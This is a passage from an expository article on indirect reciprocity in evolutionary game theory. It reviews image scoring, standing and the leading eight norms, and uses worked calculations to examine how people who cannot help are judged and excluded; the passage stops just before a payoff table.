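# Indirect reciprocity when people differ in what they can give

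## How reputation pays for helping when everyone is equally able

In indirect reciprocity, one person helps another, a third person sees it or hears of it, and the third person later helps the first. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term, and evolutionary theorists study the mechanism as one explanation for why people make sacrifices for strangers they will probably never meet again. Kinship explains help among relatives, and direct reciprocity explains favours between two people who deal with each other repeatedly, but neither explains much about help for strangers. Most of the theory assumes that everyone can help equally well and needs help equally often. Models in which people differ in wealth, strength or how often they need others all modify this equal case, so their results are hard to understand without it.

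*Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment* (van Apeldoorn and Schram, 2016) found that people were more likely to help those who had a record of helping others. The experiment took place in an online community of 5.5 million members, where travellers can ask local members for a service, which the locals provide free and at some cost to themselves. The researchers invented several Dutch and Israeli travellers, both men and women, so no member could have been repaying a favour from them. All the profiles had equally warm references, but only half had references showing that the traveller had provided the service to others. The researchers sent 189 requests around the world. Members accepted 28.1% of the requests from profiles with a record of service straight away, compared with 12.9% of the requests from the rest.

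The sample is small, and the record of service made no significant difference among the Israeli women. Van Apeldoorn and Schram also leave open whether members were rewarding past service or simply trusted people who had given it. Still, members more often helped strangers who had helped other strangers, as the theory predicts.

### The donation game

Theorists model helping with the donation game, which randomly pairs two people from a population and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse, in which case neither gains nor loses anything. In an experiment with Swiss students, described in the review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski set c at 2 francs and b at 4. Each student played under a pseudonym, six times as donor and six times as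 recipient. Before deciding, donors could look up the recipient's earlier choices. A donor who thinks only of the current round keeps the 2 francs. But if everyone gives, each student gains a net 2 francs from every two turns, one as donor and one as recipient.

Reputation, the label that a population attaches to a person because of past conduct, can make giving worthwhile. In most models the label is either good or bad. A social norm has two parts. The assessment rule determines how observers update a donor's reputation after the donor acts, and the action rule determines when a donor helps, given the donor's and recipient's reputations. Under the simplest assessment rules, called first-order, observers consider only whether the donor helped. Under second-order rules they also consider the recipient's reputation, and under third-order rules the donor's previous reputation as well.

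The models include people's mistakes. An execution error occurs when a donor means to help but fails, and an assessment error occurs when observers attach the wrong label.

The standard test of a norm is evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when everyone follows it, a few individuals who play something else earn less and so cannot invade. This assumes that strategies with higher payoffs spread, by inheritance or imitation. In practice, the two most important invaders are people who never help and people who always help. Those who always help are often the ones who destabilize the norm, even though they seem harmless.

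### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund's (1998) image scoring model, from *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, started the modern literature. Everyone begins with a score of zero. Donors gain a point for helping and lose one for refusing, whoever the recipient is. Each player has a threshold k and helps only recipients whose score is at least k, so players with a very low k help everybody and those with a very high k help nobody.

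Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with b = 1 and c = 0.1, and drew 125 random pairs per generation, so each player had two or three interactions in a lifetime on average. The population started with a random mix of thresholds and by generation 166 had settled on k = 0, the most discriminating of the cooperative strategies. When they added a small rate of mutation, cooperation did not last. Unconditional helpers spread by chance, because they do just as well as discriminators when nearly everyone has a good score. Once these helpers were common, defectors could exploit them, until discriminators drove the defectors out and the cycle began again.

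Discrimination also depends on players knowing each other's scores. In a simplified version with two scores, Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation can be stable only if q, the probability of knowing another player's score, exceeds c/b. In simulations where about ten bystanders saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20 but only 18% in groups of 100.

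Image scoring has a deeper problem, which Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 2001. A donor gains nothing by considering the recipient's score. A donor who helps gives up c but improves their own score, which will bring future help worth V. Both amounts are the same whether the recipient's score is good or bad, because observers credit the donor for helping regardless of who benefits. The donor therefore does best by helping both kinds of recipient if V exceeds c, and neither if V is smaller than c. Image scoring relies on donors helping recipients with good scores and refusing those with bad ones, but this is never the donor's best plan.

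Nowak and Sigmund themselves noted that discriminators lower their own scores when they punish low scorers. Their simulations also suggest that cooperation nearly disappears if donors act only to protect their own scores. When strategies could respond only to the player's own score, and not to the recipient's, cooperation fell below 0.1%.

Some changes to image scoring address this objection. Observers can overlook a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, which makes V exactly equal to c once errors are negligible. A donor is then indifferent between helping and refusing, so discriminating doesn't lower the donor's payoff. But *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) shows that every other strategy earns the same payoff under this rule, so other strategies can drift into the population. A rule from Ulrich Berger, reported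 in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2015), is more promising. Observers sample two of a person's past acts and tolerate a single refusal, which can sustain cooperation stably. The objection is therefore decisive against plain image scoring but weaker against the whole class of rules that ignore the recipient.

### Standing and the leading eight

The more direct repair is to stop blaming people for refusing someone who deserves refusal. The economist Robert Sugden had proposed such a rule, called standing, in 1986, before image scoring existed. Everyone starts in good standing. A donor loses it by refusing a recipient in good standing and regains it by helping. Refusing a recipient in bad standing doesn't change the donor's standing. The recipient's reputation now matters to a selfish donor, because refusing always saves c but puts the donor's standing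 at risk only when the recipient is in good standing.

Standing is one of many possible norms. With two reputations and two possible acts, there are 256 assessment rules up to the third order and 16 action rules, which makes 4,096 combinations. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all of them in 2004 and found eight, known as the leading eight, that are evolutionarily stable and produce high levels of cooperation.

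Under all eight norms, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation, refusing a good recipient earns a bad one, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The norms differ only in how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses one. Each of these three verdicts can be either good or bad, which gives eight combinations.

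Each pair of letters in the table gives the verdict on a donor who helps, then on one who refuses, with G for good and B for bad. The names follow Glynatsi and colleagues, and the three groups follow *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (Martinez-Vaquero, 2023).

| Group | Norm | Good donor, good recipient | Good donor, bad recipient | Bad donor, good recipient | Bad donor, bad recipient | What a bad donor does to a bad recipient |
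|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | L1 (Standing) | G / B | G / G | G / B | G / B | helps |
| I | L2 (Consistent Standing) | G / B | B / G | G / B | G / B | helps |
| II | L3 (Simple Standing) | G / B | G / G | G / B | G / G | refuses |
| II | L4 | G / B | G / G | G / B | B / G | refuses |
| II | L5 | G / B | B / G | G / B | G / G | refuses |
| II | L6 (Stern Judging) | G / B | B / G | G / B | B / G | refuses |
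| III | L7 (Staying) | G / B | G / G | G / B | B / B | refuses |
| III | L8 (Judging) | G / B | B / G | G / B | B / B | refuses |

All eight have the same action rule in the other three situations. A donor helps a good recipient, whatever the donor's own reputation, and a good donor refuses to help a bad recipient.

Martinez-Vaquero groups the norms by how well they hold off free-riders. The groups also differ in what happens when a donor in bad standing meets a recipient in bad standing. In group I, the donor can regain good standing by helping. In group II, refusing to help is enough to regain it, which Sigmund finds odd. In group III, the donor can't regain it at that meeting and has to wait for a recipient in good standing.

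These eight are stable in the sense that no one gains by switching to another action rule while the assessment rule stays fixed. People with a different assessment rule might still spread. The stability also requires everyone to agree on everyone else's reputation. Sigmund estimates what happens if people instead keep private lists of who is good and each sees only a small share of interactions. Under Stern Judging, the lists become random, so any person is good in another's eyes half of the time. Under Simple Standing, the share is 1/(1 + √ε), where ε is the rate of execution errors, so with an error rate of 1% people still think well of each other about 91% of the time. Small differences between the rules in the table can therefore matter a great deal when gossip is imperfect.

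*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) looks beyond the donation game. It evaluates 1,048,576 combinations of norm and strategy across every two-player dilemma in which mutual cooperation is the best joint outcome. These include snowdrift games, where the best reply to a partner who refuses is to cooperate, and stag hunts, where each player does best by matching the other. The most successful combinations shared a property called consistency: observers give a good reputation to exactly those who act as the action rule prescribes. Among the leading eight, only L2 and L6 are consistent. In the limit of rare errors, only L2 stayed stable in every dilemma, because its followers also make amends by cooperating whenever their own standing is bad. In the donation game with rare errors, all eight remain stable as long as b exceeds c.

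The leading eight are norms that could last if a population adopted them, but whether real people reason this way is less clear. Sigmund notes that many participants in experiments seem content with first-order judgments, possibly because anything more is tiring. Glynatsi and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether people excuse justified refusals.

### When standing is worth its price

The condition for standing to be stable fits in one line, and the argument behind it is short. Suppose that everyone else follows the standing norm, and leave errors aside. A donor in good standing meets a recipient in good standing. Helping costs c and changes nothing else. Refusing saves c, but the donor is now in bad standing until the next turn as donor, when an act of help will restore it. In the meantime, every time this person needs help, the others refuse, and each refusal costs b. Let r be the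 expected number of such occasions to receive help before the next chance to restore one's standing. Refusing then saves c and loses r × b on average, so helping pays if

r × b > c.

A donor who refuses to help a recipient in bad standing saves c and faces no penalty. Following both parts of the rule is therefore in the donor's interest, which is not true under image scoring.

The size of r depends on how long people go on interacting. Take a group of n people in which each round has one random donor and one random recipient, so that a given person is donor with probability 1/n and recipient with probability 1/n. Let the game last m rounds on average, with the same chance of ending after every round; the chance of another round is then w = (m − 1)/m. Count from the moment just after the refusal. If another round comes, the person may be its recipient, which adds one missed benefit and leaves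 the count running. The person may be its donor, which ends the count. Or the round may involve other people, and the count runs on unchanged. In symbols:

r = w × [(1/n)(1 + r) + (1 − 2/n) r].

Solving for r and putting in w gives

r = (m − 1)/(n + m − 1).

With m = 500 rounds and n = 100 people, each person is a donor and a recipient about five times each, and r = 499/599, or 0.83. Standing then holds if the benefit is more than 1.2 times the cost. With only 100 rounds, r drops to about 0.5, and the benefit has to be about twice the cost. r never rises above 1, however long the game lasts, because each person is as likely to be the next donor as the next recipient.

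Glynatsi and colleagues derive the same upper limit in a different way. In an endless game under a second-order norm such as Simple Standing, a good reputation is worth exactly one extra benefit b, which is the case r = 1. They also derive exact conditions under noise. For L3 and L6, b/c must exceed 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − δ)], where μ is the rate of assessment errors, μₑ the rate of execution errors and δ the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. If all three rates are 10%, the benefit must be at least 1.54 times the cost. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) models learning agents and finds a condition of the same form, with the weight that agents place on the future in place of r. In that model, all eight norms survive if this weight exceeds c/b and reputations are almost always visible.

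### The recipient's means do not enter

The condition r × b > c does not depend on what the recipient can do. The donor bears the cost c, and b is the help that the donor will later get, or miss, from other people. The benefit to the current recipient is separate, which is easy to overlook because the two benefits are the same size when everyone is equally able. The recipient matters only through his or her standing. A donor therefore loses as much by refusing someone who will never be able to give anything as by refusing the most capable person in the group, provided that observers hold both in good standing.

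People with nothing to give will repeatedly fail to help good recipients, and the leading eight's table doesn't distinguish those who could not help from those who would not. The standard theory treats inability only as noise. Glynatsi and colleagues mention a lack of resources as one cause of execution errors, and in their model everyone makes such errors at the same rate. In real populations, some people make them far more often than others. A member of the travellers' community who had no means of providing the service would have had the same empty record as the profiles that did badly.

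Once people differ, each letter in the condition can take a different value for each person, and equality can fail in three ways.

One difference between people is wealth, which affects how much helping costs them. The same act may be trivial for a rich donor and ruinous for a poor one, and someone with no resources cannot do it at all. The poor can then fall below the threshold while the rich stay above it.

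People can also differ in how much benefit they can give. A donor who refuses to help then risks losing the average benefit that everyone who might have helped her later could give, so a very able person has little to lose if the people around her can do little for her. Plain standing contains no information about who can give much, though Leimar and Hammerstein also examined a version in which standing indicates a person's quality.

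The remaining difference is in how often people give and need help. The ceiling of 1 on r came from assuming that each person is donor and recipient equally often. Without that assumption, r in a long game is how often a person needs help divided by how often others ask them for it. Someone who needs help once for every five times they are asked has an r of 0.2, so good standing is worth keeping only if the benefit of receiving help is more than five times the cost of giving it.

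## How people who cannot help are judged

Biologists use the term "phenotypic defector" for an individual who fails to help because they are unable to, not as a strategy. An organism's phenotype is its actual condition, as opposed to the genes it carries. A sick or very young animal may have inherited a tendency to share food but have none to share. Illness, poverty and old age can likewise leave people willing but unable to help.

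Strategies that earn little die out, but the inability to help persists because people keep falling ill or losing their money, however badly others in that position have fared. A population can therefore lose everyone who chooses to defect and still contain people who never help.

### Why their presence can steady cooperation

In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of image scoring, cooperation repeatedly collapsed after unconditional helpers had spread by chance. Arnon Lotem, Michael Fishman and Lewi Stone found in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals* (1999) that phenotypic defectors, who are unable to help, can prevent this collapse. When they are present, discriminators keep an advantage over unconditional helpers, who keep spending resources on people who never help.

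Discriminators are harmed too, since image scoring lowers a person's score for every refusal. A simplified calculation shows how the two effects balance. In every round, each person is donor once and recipient once, with different partners. Everyone starts with a good score, and afterwards the score depends only on the person's last act as donor. Let z be the share of discriminators in the population. A good score in the next round brings extra help worth zb on average, because only discriminators look at scores. If everyone plays exactly N rounds, a donor who helps loses c and later gains zb on average, except in the last round, when helping brings no later gain.

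Discriminators and unconditional helpers treat only bad recipients differently, and there are none in the first round. Suppose that a share k of recipients is bad in every later round. The unconditional helper then spends (N − 1)kc more than the discriminator and gets back (N − 2)kzb more. They do equally well when

zb = c(N − 1)/(N − 2).

Discriminators do better than unconditional helpers when they are rarer than this, because a bad score then does little harm, and worse when they are more common, so the population settles at this mixture. A defector who enters it saves Nc but loses (N − 1)zb, and so ends up c/(N − 2) worse off than an unconditional helper, or a third of c with five rounds. The defector's loss is actually larger, because discriminators who refuse someone become bad themselves and bad scores accumulate over the rounds. But if k is zero, the mixture drifts as it did in the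 simulations.

People who can't help do not fare too badly when some able donors help unconditionally, because those donors still help them. If the recipient gains three times what the donor gives up, the game lasts five rounds and 30% of people can never help, roughly a third of able donors are unconditional helpers.

Tom Sherratt and Gilbert Roberts extended the argument to direct reciprocity in *The role of phenotypic defectors in stabilizing reciprocal altruism* (2001). Suppose two people meet ten times and one of them can never help. An unconditional helper loses 10c to this partner, while someone who helps once and then copies the partner's last move loses only c. Refusing this partner doesn't damage the conditional helper's relations with anyone else, whereas under image scoring it would.

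### How far the result holds

Leimar and Hammerstein objected that Lotem and colleagues had allowed too few strategies. Players could help everyone, help no one or discriminate, but they couldn't act on their own scores alone. This restriction matters in the five-round example. At the balanced mixture, a player who helps in any of the first four rounds gives up c and gets back 4/3 of c, whoever receives the help. So the best plan is to help everyone for four rounds, including those who can never help, and no one in the fifth. A player who does this earns c more than the unconditional helpers. Once such players are common, players give little help in the fifth round, so helping in the fourth no longer benefits them, and cooperation breaks down round by round, from the last to the first.

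A second problem appears even with only the original three strategies. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd found that image scoring can't sustain indirect reciprocity once people sometimes fail to help by mistake, whereas standing can. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, note that the same result applies when people fail to help for lack of resources. Panchanathan and Boyd assumed a constant probability of another round, so every act of help has the same expected return. If discriminators and unconditional helpers do equally well, that return must equal c. Defectors, who neither help nor get the return, then do just as well as both. They can therefore spread by chance, and once chance pushes the share of discriminators below the balance point, defectors take over.

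Fishman's 2003 model includes people who defect involuntarily because they are in need themselves. Contrary to earlier work, he found that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can repel defectors. Brandt and Sigmund attribute the disagreement to the number of rounds, which Fishman held constant.

They consider both assumptions unrealistic, because people join a population one by one and at different times. In their model, defectors again do as well as everyone else at the balance point, even if the number of rounds is constant. When everyone starts together, no one has a bad score in the first round, so discriminators help everyone then. A newcomer to an existing population meets recipients with bad scores from the start, so the unconditional helper spends Nkc more than the discriminator and gets back (N − 1)kzb more. Compared with the unconditional helper, the defector saves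 Nc and forgoes (N − 1)zb. Both comparisons break even at the same z, so the margin that kept defectors out disappears.

Brandt and Sigmund propose a solution in which people's circles of acquaintances grow with age. Discriminators then know more scores each round, so they refuse more often than in the round before. They save money on the current round's refusals but are punished for the previous round's, which were fewer. This advantage raises the balance point to a level at which helping earns more than it costs, and defectors lose. This requires that people know enough about each other on average and that most live through more than one round.

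Image scoring also depends on unconditional helpers. Sigmund finds that if everyone is a discriminator and each person sees only a small share of interactions, any rate of failed help eventually gives everyone a bad image. Each failure leads to a refusal, which gives the person who refused a bad image as well. Discriminators can repair their image by helping an unconditional helper, whose image is reliably good.

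Image scoring can be stable even without phenotypic defectors. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) divides a large population into neighbourhoods. People observe their neighbours' acts directly but know strangers only by their image scores. A population that copies neighbours' last moves and discriminates among strangers by score can resist both unconditional helpers and defectors if neighbourhoods are small and interactions with neighbours and strangers are suitably balanced.

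The most cooperative strategies in this model are forgiving. A donor helps a neighbour if either the neighbour's recent conduct or public reputation is good. This benefits a person who has failed to help once, but not one who can never help, because that person's conduct and reputation are both poor.

In the models of Lotem and colleagues and of Sherratt and Roberts, discriminators refuse to help people who cannot help others, and these refusals support cooperation among the able. The models explain why the able might keep helping each other but give no reason to help those who can't.

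### A minority that can never help

Standing excuses refusals to people in bad standing, so it may treat people who cannot help better. A short calculation for the leading eight norms shows how much better. Suppose a minority, with share s of the population, can never help, everyone else always can, and everyone agrees on reputations and makes no mistakes. Those who can help follow the norm by helping people in good standing and refusing the rest, and they stay in good standing under all eight norms.

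Members of the minority refuse whoever they meet. If the recipient is in good standing, every one of the eight norms assigns the donor a bad reputation. If the recipient is in bad standing, the verdict depends on the norm. Under the four norms of group II, L3 to L6, refusing a bad recipient always earns good standing, even for a donor who was in bad standing. Let g be the fraction of the minority in good standing. The able are all in good standing, so a random recipient is in bad standing with probability s(1 − g). A member of the minority is therefore in good standing after a turn as donor with exactly that probability:

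g = s(1 − g), which gives g = s/(1 + s).

For s = 0.3, g is 23%. If everyone starts in good standing and acts as a donor once per round, g falls to zero after the first round, rises to 30%, drops to 21%, and then settles near 23%.

Under the four norms of groups I and III, a donor in bad standing who refuses a bad recipient stays in bad standing. Donors can regain good standing only by helping someone, which the minority can't do. Once members of the minority have refused a recipient in good standing, they never recover, and g falls to zero. Mistakes barely change this. If observers misjudge one act in a hundred, less than 2% of the minority is in good standing at any time under the group III norms.

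Able people help helpless people at exactly the rate g. When 30% of people are helpless (s = 0.3) and the norm is in group II, an able person gets help in 70% of their turns as recipient, missing out only when the donor is helpless. A helpless person gets help in 16% of their turns.

The few helpless people who regain good standing can do so only by refusing someone in bad standing, and everyone in bad standing is also helpless. Small minorities do worst because their members rarely meet each other. When helpless people make up 5% of the population, less than 5% of them are in good standing, and even when they make up 50%, only a third are. Sigmund finds the rule that lets them recover odd, and nobody designed it to be lenient toward people with nothing to give.

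The minority who cannot help also weaken the incentive for everyone else to help each other. Good standing brings help only when the next donor is able to give it, so for the group II norms the condition r × b > c becomes r × b × (1 − s) > c. In the earlier example with 100 people and 500 rounds, if 30% of people cannot help (s = 0.3), b has to be 1.7 times c, up from 1.2 times.

### Inability that passes

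The results change if the same amount of inability is spread across everyone instead of falling permanently on some people. Suppose each person is unable to help in a random 30% of their turns as donor. Under a group II norm, a donor is in bad standing after a turn only if they were unable to help a recipient in good standing. If x is the share of people in bad standing, then x = 0.3(1 − x), so 23% of people are in bad standing and 77% are in good standing.

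Applying the same reasoning to the other norms gives the figures below, which show the share of people in good standing when 30% of donors cannot help.

| Norms | The able, if the same people are always unable | The helpless minority | Everyone, if inability rotates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 100% | 0% | 76% |
| Group II | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| Group III | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Under group II norms, the average is 77% and donors give help in 54% of all encounters, whether inability rotates or is permanent. Permanence changes only who receives the help. Everyone gets help about half the time when inability rotates, but when it is permanent, the able get help in 70% of their turns and the helpless in 16%. Someone who measured only the overall amount of help could therefore find the two societies equally cooperative.

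Sugden had the rotating case in mind when he proposed standing. He compared his model to sick clubs, whose members paid in while they were healthy and drew support when they fell ill. In each round, one of the n members, chosen at random, is in need, and each of the others decides whether to pay c to give that member b. In a club of ten where b is three times c, a member pays 9c and receives 27c on average over ten rounds. The arrangement works as insurance, because a healthy member helps someone who can give nothing back at the moment and later receives help on the same terms.

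In Sugden's game, members have no duty to contribute while they are sick, so illness does not affect anyone's record. In Fishman's model, people in need may still meet others who want their help, and they fail to give it. The rules for reputation must therefore cover that failure.

Insurance of this kind works only if roles reverse while people still remember the earlier help. A healthy member gains nothing from it if he already knows that he will stay well and another member will be ill in every round. People might agree to support the permanently ill before anyone knows who they will be, but once they know, the able have no insurance motive to keep helping. Their only remaining selfish reason to help is to maintain their own standing, and that reason applies only if the ill person remains in good standing.

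### Excuses and pretenders

The obvious remedy is to excuse people who can't help. If everyone could see when a person was unable to help, observers could leave that person's standing unchanged. People who can never help would then start in good standing and stay there, and those who can help would have to help them every time or lose their own standing. Each donor would benefit from doing so if b is three times c, s is 0.3 and r is 0.83, because r × b × (1 − s) is then about 1.7 times c.

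When people who cannot help are excused, an able person gains an average of 1.1c for every turn as donor and turn as recipient, compared with 1.4c under the norms that exclude this minority altogether. No able person can avoid this loss by refusing alone.

The harder problem is that observers often cannot tell who is unable to help. An able person who passes as unable saves c every time and keeps a good standing. Panchanathan and Boyd raised the related difficulty that judging by standing requires information about donors' intent, while image scoring requires information only about their acts.

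*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between accepting excuses and ignoring them. People first decide whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing normally costs γ and produces a benefit β for others. With probability p, a person faces hardship, such as illness or a crisis, and the cost rises to γH. Since γ < β < γH, contributing is worthwhile for the group in normal times and wasteful under hardship.

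Observers see who contributed but not why others didn't. People who free-ride under hardship always appear justified, while those who free-ride in normal times appear justified with probability ε, a measure of plausible deniability.

Each person then meets a series of strangers. A stranger can trust the person by giving up c to provide b, and the person can repay the trust by doing the same in return or keep the gain and give nothing back. People differ in patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they value the next round relative to the present one. Only those with δ of at least c/b repay trust. Patient people are also more willing to contribute, so strangers can partly judge a person's trustworthiness by whether he or she contributed.

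The model has two cooperative equilibria. Under the rigid norm, strangers trust only contributors. Under the flexible norm, they also trust anyone who appears to have had a good excuse for not contributing. Under both norms, later strangers trust those who repaid last time and distrust those who cheated.

The flexible norm survives only if people with apparent excuses are trustworthy often enough. Let T be the share of people patient enough to repay trust and F the share impatient enough to free-ride in normal times. The condition is

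pT / [p + (1 − p)εF] ≥ c/b.

The numerator is the share of the population who have genuine excuses and will reciprocate if trusted. The denominator is the share who appear to have an excuse, including those who are pretending.

Suppose that b is twice c, T is 60% and F is 20%. If hardship strikes 20% of people, strangers can accept excuses as long as no more than 25% of shirkers get away with theirs. If it strikes only 5%, the limit drops to about 5%. (The true limits are tighter because F rises somewhat with ε.) Rare hardship is therefore harder to excuse, because pretenders make up a larger share of those who appear to suffer it. Small minorities also fared worst under the leading eight, though for a different reason.

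Lie-Panis and colleagues find that only the flexible norm can last when people are patient and excuses are hard to fake. The rigid norm fails there because strangers would do better to trust people with apparent excuses. As people become less patient and excuses become easier to fake, at first either norm is possible, and then only the rigid one is. When people are too impatient, even contributors are untrustworthy and neither norm works.

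The rigid norm, which accepts no excuses, deters some people from pretending they can't help. With γ at 0.5 and b at 2, as in the model's illustrations, everyone whose patience δ is at least 0.25 contributes in normal times under the rigid norm. Under the flexible norm with ε at 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.42, so people between these values contribute only under the rigid norm. But the rigid norm also leads very patient people to contribute during hardship, when they lose 2 to give others 0.75.

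The model predicts that people should excuse visible injuries more readily than stress or fatigue, and friends more readily than strangers. Lie-Panis and colleagues give pregnancy as an example: women receive more accommodation late in pregnancy than early on, when their needs may be comparable but are harder to see. They also cite evidence that people favour strict eligibility rules for welfare when they think recipients are lazy rather than unlucky. Better verification can make excuses safe, and so can rewards that leave the strong with nothing to gain by posing as weak.

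This model fits permanent inability less well. Everyone has the same probability of hardship, which can occur only once, before the series of strangers begins. Hardship also makes contributing harder but never impossible, so a patient enough person can always satisfy the rigid norm. If γH is so large that people in hardship cannot contribute, the rigid norm produces no contributions from them. It still deters pretenders, but people with genuine excuses lose the trust of every later stranger and cannot regain it, because the collective action never recurs.

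Strangers in this model trust a person because they expect that same person to repay them. Under the flexible norm, they can forgive a failure to contribute as long as the person will be able to give later. They would have no reason to trust someone who could never repay, even if nobody doubted that person's excuse.

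## When good standing marks ability and the able help each other

In the models so far, the inability to help was a complication. Leimar and Hammerstein gave it a more central role in their 2001 paper, which also contains their objection to image scoring. They described a version of standing, which they called state-dependent reciprocity, in which inability is the normal reason for refusing someone who deserves help. Under this strategy, a good reputation shows that a person was recently able to help, and able people end up helping mostly each other.

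### Standing as an estimate of ability

Each person is in either a high state or a low state, and only that person knows which. Helping costs c1 in the high state and a larger amount, c0, in the low state. If c0 is large enough, a person in the low state is in effect unable to help. People move between the states as they fall ill and recover, or lose money and earn it back. Suppose that between one turn as donor and the next, an able person becomes unable with probability u and an unable person recovers with probability v. The able share of the population, w (a letter that no longer stands for the chance of another round), then settles at

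w = v/(u + v).

People in the high state help recipients in good standing, and people in the low state help nobody. Observers can't see anyone's state, so anyone who refuses to help a recipient in good standing loses their own good standing, even if they were in the low state.

Because only able people help, a person's standing is also an estimate of their ability. If u = 6% and v = 14%, then w = 70%, so a person with no record has a 70% chance of being able. Someone who helped at their last turn was able then, and has a 94% chance of being able at the next. Someone who refused a good recipient was unable, and has only a 14% chance of being able at the next turn. Standing helps predict ability because people tend to stay able or unable from one turn to the next. If each person's state were independent between turns, with w still at 70%, u would be 30% and v would be 70%, and a person's last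 act would not help predict their next one.

Able people help those in good standing, who are mostly able themselves, so the able form a coalition whose members help each other. A member who falls into the low state drops out the first time they refuse to help another member. If only helping can restore standing, they stay out for at least seven turns on average (1/0.14), until they help again. Sugden's sick clubs supported members for as long as they were ill, while this coalition supports them only until the first request they cannot meet.

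The strategy is stable if good standing is worth more than c1 and less than c0. If it is worth less than c1, even able people do better by refusing. If it is worth more than c0, people in the low state also do better by helping, so standing no longer separates the two groups.

### The same idea between two people

Leimar first developed the idea for direct reciprocity in two 1997 papers, *Reciprocity and communication of partner quality* and *Repeated games*. It explains why a partner's past conduct should help predict what the partner will do next, a question that André (2010), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity*, considers neglected.

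Suppose everyone plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Then only rare deviants ever defect, and the best response depends on what kind of deviant they are. Retaliation is right against someone who always defects, but forgiveness is better against someone who defects once and then plays tit for tat. If most deviants are of the second kind, unconditional cooperators do better than tit for tat and can replace it. Most models avoid the problem by allowing only a few consistent types of player, such as defectors and reciprocators. André finds this implausible for humans, whose brains evolved to adapt behaviour to circumstances.

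If costs and benefits vary between people and over time, past conduct is informative for a different reason. In André's version of Leimar's model, two partners take turns to help or refuse, and each privately knows whether mutual help is currently worthwhile for them (b1 > c1) or not (b2 ≤ c2). A state-dependent reciprocator copies the partner's last move when mutual help is worthwhile and refuses when it isn't. In one illustration, a player refuses in round four because mutual help is no longer worthwhile for him. His partner refuses in return, although her own situation hasn't changed, and cooperation resumes in round eight after he has recovered and helped again. Neither has a reason to pretend, because a person who loses from mutual help doesn't want to start it and a person who gains from it doesn't want to provoke a refusal.

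André accepts Leimar's idea but not his proof. Leimar assumed that any departure from the strategy is more likely to be a slip than the sign of a different strategy. That is hard to believe after someone has departed from it three times, and the assumption would make some forms of reciprocity stable even if payoffs never varied. André's own proof drops the assumption but adds other restrictions. Situations must be able to change but seldom do so before the relationship ends, and c1 × c2 must be at least b1 × b2. For example, if both benefits are 1 and c1 is 0.25, helping in the bad situation must cost at least 4. These conditions are sufficient for stability, but other strategies can be stable too, and André doesn't establish which would evolve.

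*Egg-trading worms start reciprocation with caution, respond with confidence* provides some evidence that animals take a partner's capacity into account. In the study, hermaphroditic worms offered bigger clutches of eggs to large partners than to small ones, and offered them sooner. They also gave fewer eggs when making the first donation than when responding to one.

A worm that favours a large partner can expect more eggs from that partner, whereas third parties repay the able donors in Leimar and Hammerstein's coalition. The coalition therefore depends on how observers judge refusals. If observers also condemned refusals to help the weak, able people would have the same reason to help the weak as to help each other.

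### How many able people the coalition needs

As with the helpless minority, good standing brings help only when the next donor is able to give it. Consider an early round, when nearly everyone is still in good standing, including the weak. An able donor who refuses a good recipient saves c1 but loses help worth wb on average at each of the r occasions to receive it before the next turn as donor. At that turn, the refuser pays c1 to regain good standing, but a donor who had not refused would also pay c1, so this cost cancels out. Helping therefore pays if

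w × r × b > c1.

The group II norms gave the same condition, with 1 − s in place of w. The formula that Glynatsi and colleagues derive for L3 and L6 agrees with this condition when r = 1. Under their formula, b/c must exceed 1/w if people fail to help at rate 1 − w and make no other errors.

When b = 1, c1 = 0.25 and r = 0.83 (the value of r for 100 people and 500 rounds), the condition fails once w falls below about 0.30. With fewer able people than this, helping collapses even among the able, although each act of help gives the recipient four times what the helper gives up.

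The threshold of 0.30 assumes that refusers regain their standing at the next turn without extra cost. This is always true under the group II norms. Under the other norms it stops being true once the weak have lost their standing. In group III (Staying and Judging), a donor in bad standing can recover only by helping a recipient in good standing, and only a share w of recipients are. For a group of n people and m rounds, the expected number of missed occasions then rises from r to

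(m − 1)/(n + w(m − 1)).

If w is 20% in the same example, a refuser misses 2.5 occasions on average, each worth 0.2, and so loses 0.5, which is twice the cost of helping. The coalition survives until w falls to about 7%.

Group I norms have the same threshold for another reason. A refuser can regain good standing at the next turn by helping, even if the recipient is weak and in bad standing, but loses c1 by doing so. A donor in good standing would have refused the same recipient and kept c1.

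Glynatsi and colleagues find a similar effect of lasting labels when people make errors. Among the leading eight norms, the Staying norm is stable over the widest range of error rates. People lose more by refusing to help when a bad label lasts a long time, and this can hold a small coalition together.

### Inclusive and exclusive norms

State-dependent reciprocity shuts out the weak because they lose standing when they fail to help. A population could instead excuse the weak for not helping and expect the able to help them. Under this inclusive norm, an able donor who refuses a weak recipient loses standing, whereas under an exclusive norm observers condemn refusals only when the recipient is able.

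To compare the two norms, suppose everyone knows who is able, weak people can never help, and each person has one occasion to give and one to receive. Under the inclusive norm, an able person always helps, losing c, and receives b if the donor is able, for an average payoff of wb − c. Under the exclusive norm, an able person helps only able recipients, for an average of w(b − c). A weak person receives wb on average under the inclusive norm and nothing under the exclusive one. With b = 4 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

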